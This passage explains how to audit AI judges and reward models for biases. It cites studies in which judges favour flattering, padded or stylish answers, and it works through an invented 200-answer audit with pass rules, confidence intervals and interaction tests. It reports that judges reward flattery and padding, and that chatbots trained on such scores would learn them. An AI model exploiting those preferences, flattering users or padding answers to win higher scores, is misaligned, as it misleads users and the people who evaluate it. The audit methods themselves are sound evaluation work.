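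Even a perfect edit shows only that a judge has a preference, which people may share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to make pairs of answers that differed in one property, and had three people vote on each of 100 pairs per property. Models chose the version with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually liked the structure too.

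By contrast, AI judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who treated every departure from 50% as bias would try to correct both preferences, though only the preference for flattery clearly differed from what people wanted.

### Style and substance in research ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests invariance and sensitivity on a larger scale with a benchmark called SciStyleBench. The researchers took ideas from 600 papers presented at two machine-learning conferences and prepared 15 versions of each. Some versions change only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others change the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

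The benchmark has three measures:

- The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average size of the difference between a restyled version's score and a paraphrase's score. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher.
- The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language.

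Like RATE's second rewrite, the paraphrase means that both texts in the comparison have been through a rewriter. But the SBI ignores the direction of each difference, so random differences add to it instead of cancelling out. A judge with no stylistic preferences but slightly inconsistent scores would still have an SBI above zero.

| Judge and setting | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no background papers | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
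| DeepSeek-V3.2, no background papers | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no background papers | 1.354 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| OpenReviewer, with papers from the same field | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had by far the lowest SBI in the table, but it never gave the better idea a higher score. Ji and colleagues attribute this to score collapse, in which a judge gives almost everything the same score. OpenReviewer is close to the hypothetical judge that gives every answer a 4. Qwen3.5-4B was ten times as sensitive to style by this measure, but it would be much more useful for choosing between ideas.

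Across the four general-purpose judges and three settings, the averages were 0.566 for SBI, 0.504 for SRR and 0.554 for AWR. SRR counts a tie as a failure, so a score of about one half doesn't mean that the judges were guessing.

Style affected clarity scores the most. Some of that effect could be legitimate, since a grand or wordy description may be less clear. Changing the style also changed which ideas a judge would select, replacing 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

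Asking the judges to consider the influence of style barely helped. Having a small model identify the style first and pass it to the judge raised SRR to 0.759 and AWR to 0.899, but lowered SBI only to 0.501. The judges became much better at recognising substance but stayed almost as sensitive to style.

### Preparing an audit of 200 answers

In this invented example, a team audits a judge that scores helpfulness from 1 to 5. The team selects 200 answers to practical questions, such as how to reset a router, and makes four edited versions of each.

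| Edit | Example | Correct effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the advice in different words | None |
| Markdown | Adds a heading and bold text to three clear sentences | None |
| Unnecessary safety caveat | Advises consulting a professional before resetting the router | None |
| Missing step | Omits the instruction to hold the button for ten seconds | Lower |

The team can add the markdown and the caveat without changing the original words. For this reason, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used fixed templates for four of its seven kinds of edit. Padding probably requires a language model, so the team also has the model paraphrase the original without padding it, and compares the padded version with the paraphrase. A person deletes the essential step and renumbers the remaining ones. Otherwise, the judge could detect that the list jumps from 2 to 4 without identifying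 what is missing.

Software can catch some bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, rejects an edited answer if too little of the original wording remains. For maths and code, it also requires the edit to keep every number.

People still need to check whether an edit changes the answer's value, and padding is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues planned to include two edits that lengthened a sentence, but dropped both because annotator agreement fell below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Agreement was 0.689 for padding and 0.404 for adding a clause that restated part of the sentence. Part of the problem was filler such as "as is well known", which makes a claim of its own. In the first batch, most annotators thought 67% of the longer sentences claimed something different. Automatically blocking such phrases reduced this to 11%, but one annotator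 still thought describing something more precisely changed the claim.

The team therefore asks three people whether either version in each pair would help the user more, without telling them which is the original. If they disagree about too many of the padded answers, the team should rewrite the padding or leave that test out, because it can't treat a score difference as the judge's error when people don't agree on whether the padding affects helpfulness.

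### Setting the pass rules and reading the results

The team sets its rules before it sees the judge's scores, so that it can't choose a limit that the judge happens to meet. The team often compares chatbots whose averages differ by only a few tenths of a point, so it allows an irrelevant edit to change the average by at most 0.10. Experts who scored a sample of the edited answers took off about 1 point for a missing step, so the team requires the judge to take off at least half that much.

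The judge passes a test if the whole 95% confidence interval meets the rule, and fails if the whole interval breaks it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

| Edit | Rule for the average change | Average change | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Between −0.10 and +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.18 to +0.42 | Fail |
| Markdown | Between −0.10 and +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.15 | Inconclusive |
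| Unnecessary caveat | Between −0.10 and +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.05 to +0.09 | Pass |
| Missing step | −0.50 or lower | −0.25 | −0.35 to −0.15 | Fail |

Padding raised the judge's score by an average of 0.30 across 200 pairs of responses. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, so the standard error is 0.9/√200, or about 0.064, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42. The judge clearly rewards padding, since the whole interval is above zero.

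The score also drops too little when the step is missing. If the two effects add up, a padded answer without the step scores 0.05 higher than a complete answer without padding. That difference is too small to show which effect is larger, but padding can make up for most or all of the lost score. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward repetition almost as much as including the step.

The markdown effect could be zero, but the result doesn't show that the judge meets the rule, because the interval also includes 0.15, which would break it. Weon and Kang (2026) make the same distinction in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, where a correction reduces the effect of formatting on a reward model. The remaining effect could be zero, but the intervals are too wide to establish that it is. If the average markdown effect stayed at 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the team would need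 about 700 answers to show that the judge meets the rule.

### Repeating the scores

The team also scores each unedited answer a second time, as JudgeSense did with repeated prompts, to see how often the score changes by chance. This table shows how many of the 200 scores changed and by how much.

| Change in score | Same answer, scored again | Padding | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
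| −1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 150 | 95 | 120 |
| +1 | 25 | 55 | 20 |
| +2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The score stayed the same after padding in 95 of 200 cases, so *S* is 0.475 for this edit. Padding did not cause all of the changes, because the judge repeated its own score only 75% of the time. Padding accounts for the drop from 75% to 47.5%, or 27.5 percentage points.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess. They tested 15 judges, sent every original prompt twice, and counted a preference as a bias only if the lower end of the interval for its excess was above 5 percentage points.

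Removing the step changed 80 of the 200 scores, which gives an *R* of 0.40, but 20 of those scores went up. When a relevant edit makes an answer worse, the team should count only the scores that fell, which here were 60, or 30%. Chance lowered 12.5% of the scores on the repeat. Subtracting that leaves 17.5%, so the judge reacted correctly to the missing step in roughly one answer in six.

The averages and the counts can also support different conclusions. If padding raised half the scores by a point and lowered the other half by a point, the average change would be zero even though *S* was also zero. The team would then need to check which answers' scores rose.

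Repeated scoring is less useful for making the average more precise. If the team scored both versions of every answer four times and averaged the results, the standard error for padding would fall from 0.064 to about 0.056. Using the same number of requests to score 800 different answers would reduce it to 0.032. Most of the variation comes from real differences in how padding affects each answer, which scoring the same answers again does not average out.

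### Order effects

The judge in this audit scores each version in a separate request. If the team compared versions directly instead, it would have to show the judge every pair in both orders, as Soumik did, to distinguish a preference for position from a preference for padding.

The order of the answers affects some judges much less than others. Lukassen and colleagues found that general language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, but all eight typed decision models they tested did. Typed decision models are cheaper because they return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

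It also matters which answer the team edits. When one answer is already better, a judge that penalizes an edit will make more mistakes only if the edit is to the better answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. If the researchers had edited only the worse answers, the same penalty would have made the correct choice easier, and they could have missed the problem. Some penalty for an angry tone is reasonable, but not one so large that the judge chooses the worse answer more than half the time.

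Differences in length can also interfere with tests of other properties. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore tested other biases only on pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the preferred one.

### Interactions between edits

Testing one edit at a time can miss what happens when two faults occur together. Weon and Kang tested this on 353 programming problems, using a correct and a faulty solution to each, with and without explanatory comments. They ran every program to confirm that the comments had not changed whether it worked.

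Adding comments raised the reward by 0.083 for correct code and by 0.154 for faulty code. This made the reward model worse at recognising errors, as the advantage of correct code over faulty code fell from 0.158 to 0.087. The model scored a correct solution without comments higher than a faulty one with them only 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance.

The type of comment mattered more than the amount of text. A single short comment lowered the reward by about 0.2, while a longer description of what the program did raised it. A team that tested only one kind of padding could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another. The reward model was old, though, and surface features explained almost none of the variation in three current judges' scores on the same task.

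The team looks for an interaction in its own audit by making a fifth version of each answer that is padded and also lacks the essential step. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Without padding | With padding | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 3.50 | 3.80 | +0.30 |
| Missing step | 3.25 | 3.65 | +0.40 |
| Cost of the missing step | 0.25 | 0.15 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two padding effects, 0.40 − 0.30, or 0.10. The missing step lowers the score by 0.15 in padded answers instead of 0.25, so padding may be hiding the fault as well as raising the score. If the two padding effects have independent errors, with a standard error of 0.064 each, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.09. The team would need more answers to tell whether the interaction is real.

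A limited scale can also produce an apparent interaction. An answer that already scores 5 can't gain from padding, while the same answer without an essential step still has room to score higher. The team should check whether the result holds among answers that start in the middle of the scale.

### Requests for short or cautious answers

Padding a response should affect its score when the user has set a length limit, and a safety warning can be essential. If someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the warning about bleeding is the most important part of the answer, so deleting it should lower the score substantially.

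The team should sort the prompts by whether they set a length limit before it edits any answers, because mixing the two kinds can hide a bias. Suppose padding raises the score by 0.40 on 150 ordinary requests and lowers it by 0.60 on 50 requests with a length limit. The average change over all 200 is only +0.15, which understates how much the judge rewards padding when the user sets no limit.

Separate tests for these requests also show whether a correction has gone too far. Telling the judge to ignore length may remove its preference for padding, but it may then give full marks to a 300-word reply when the user asked for two sentences. A judge that ignores every safety caveat would pass the router test but fail to penalize a reply that omits the warning about ibuprofen.
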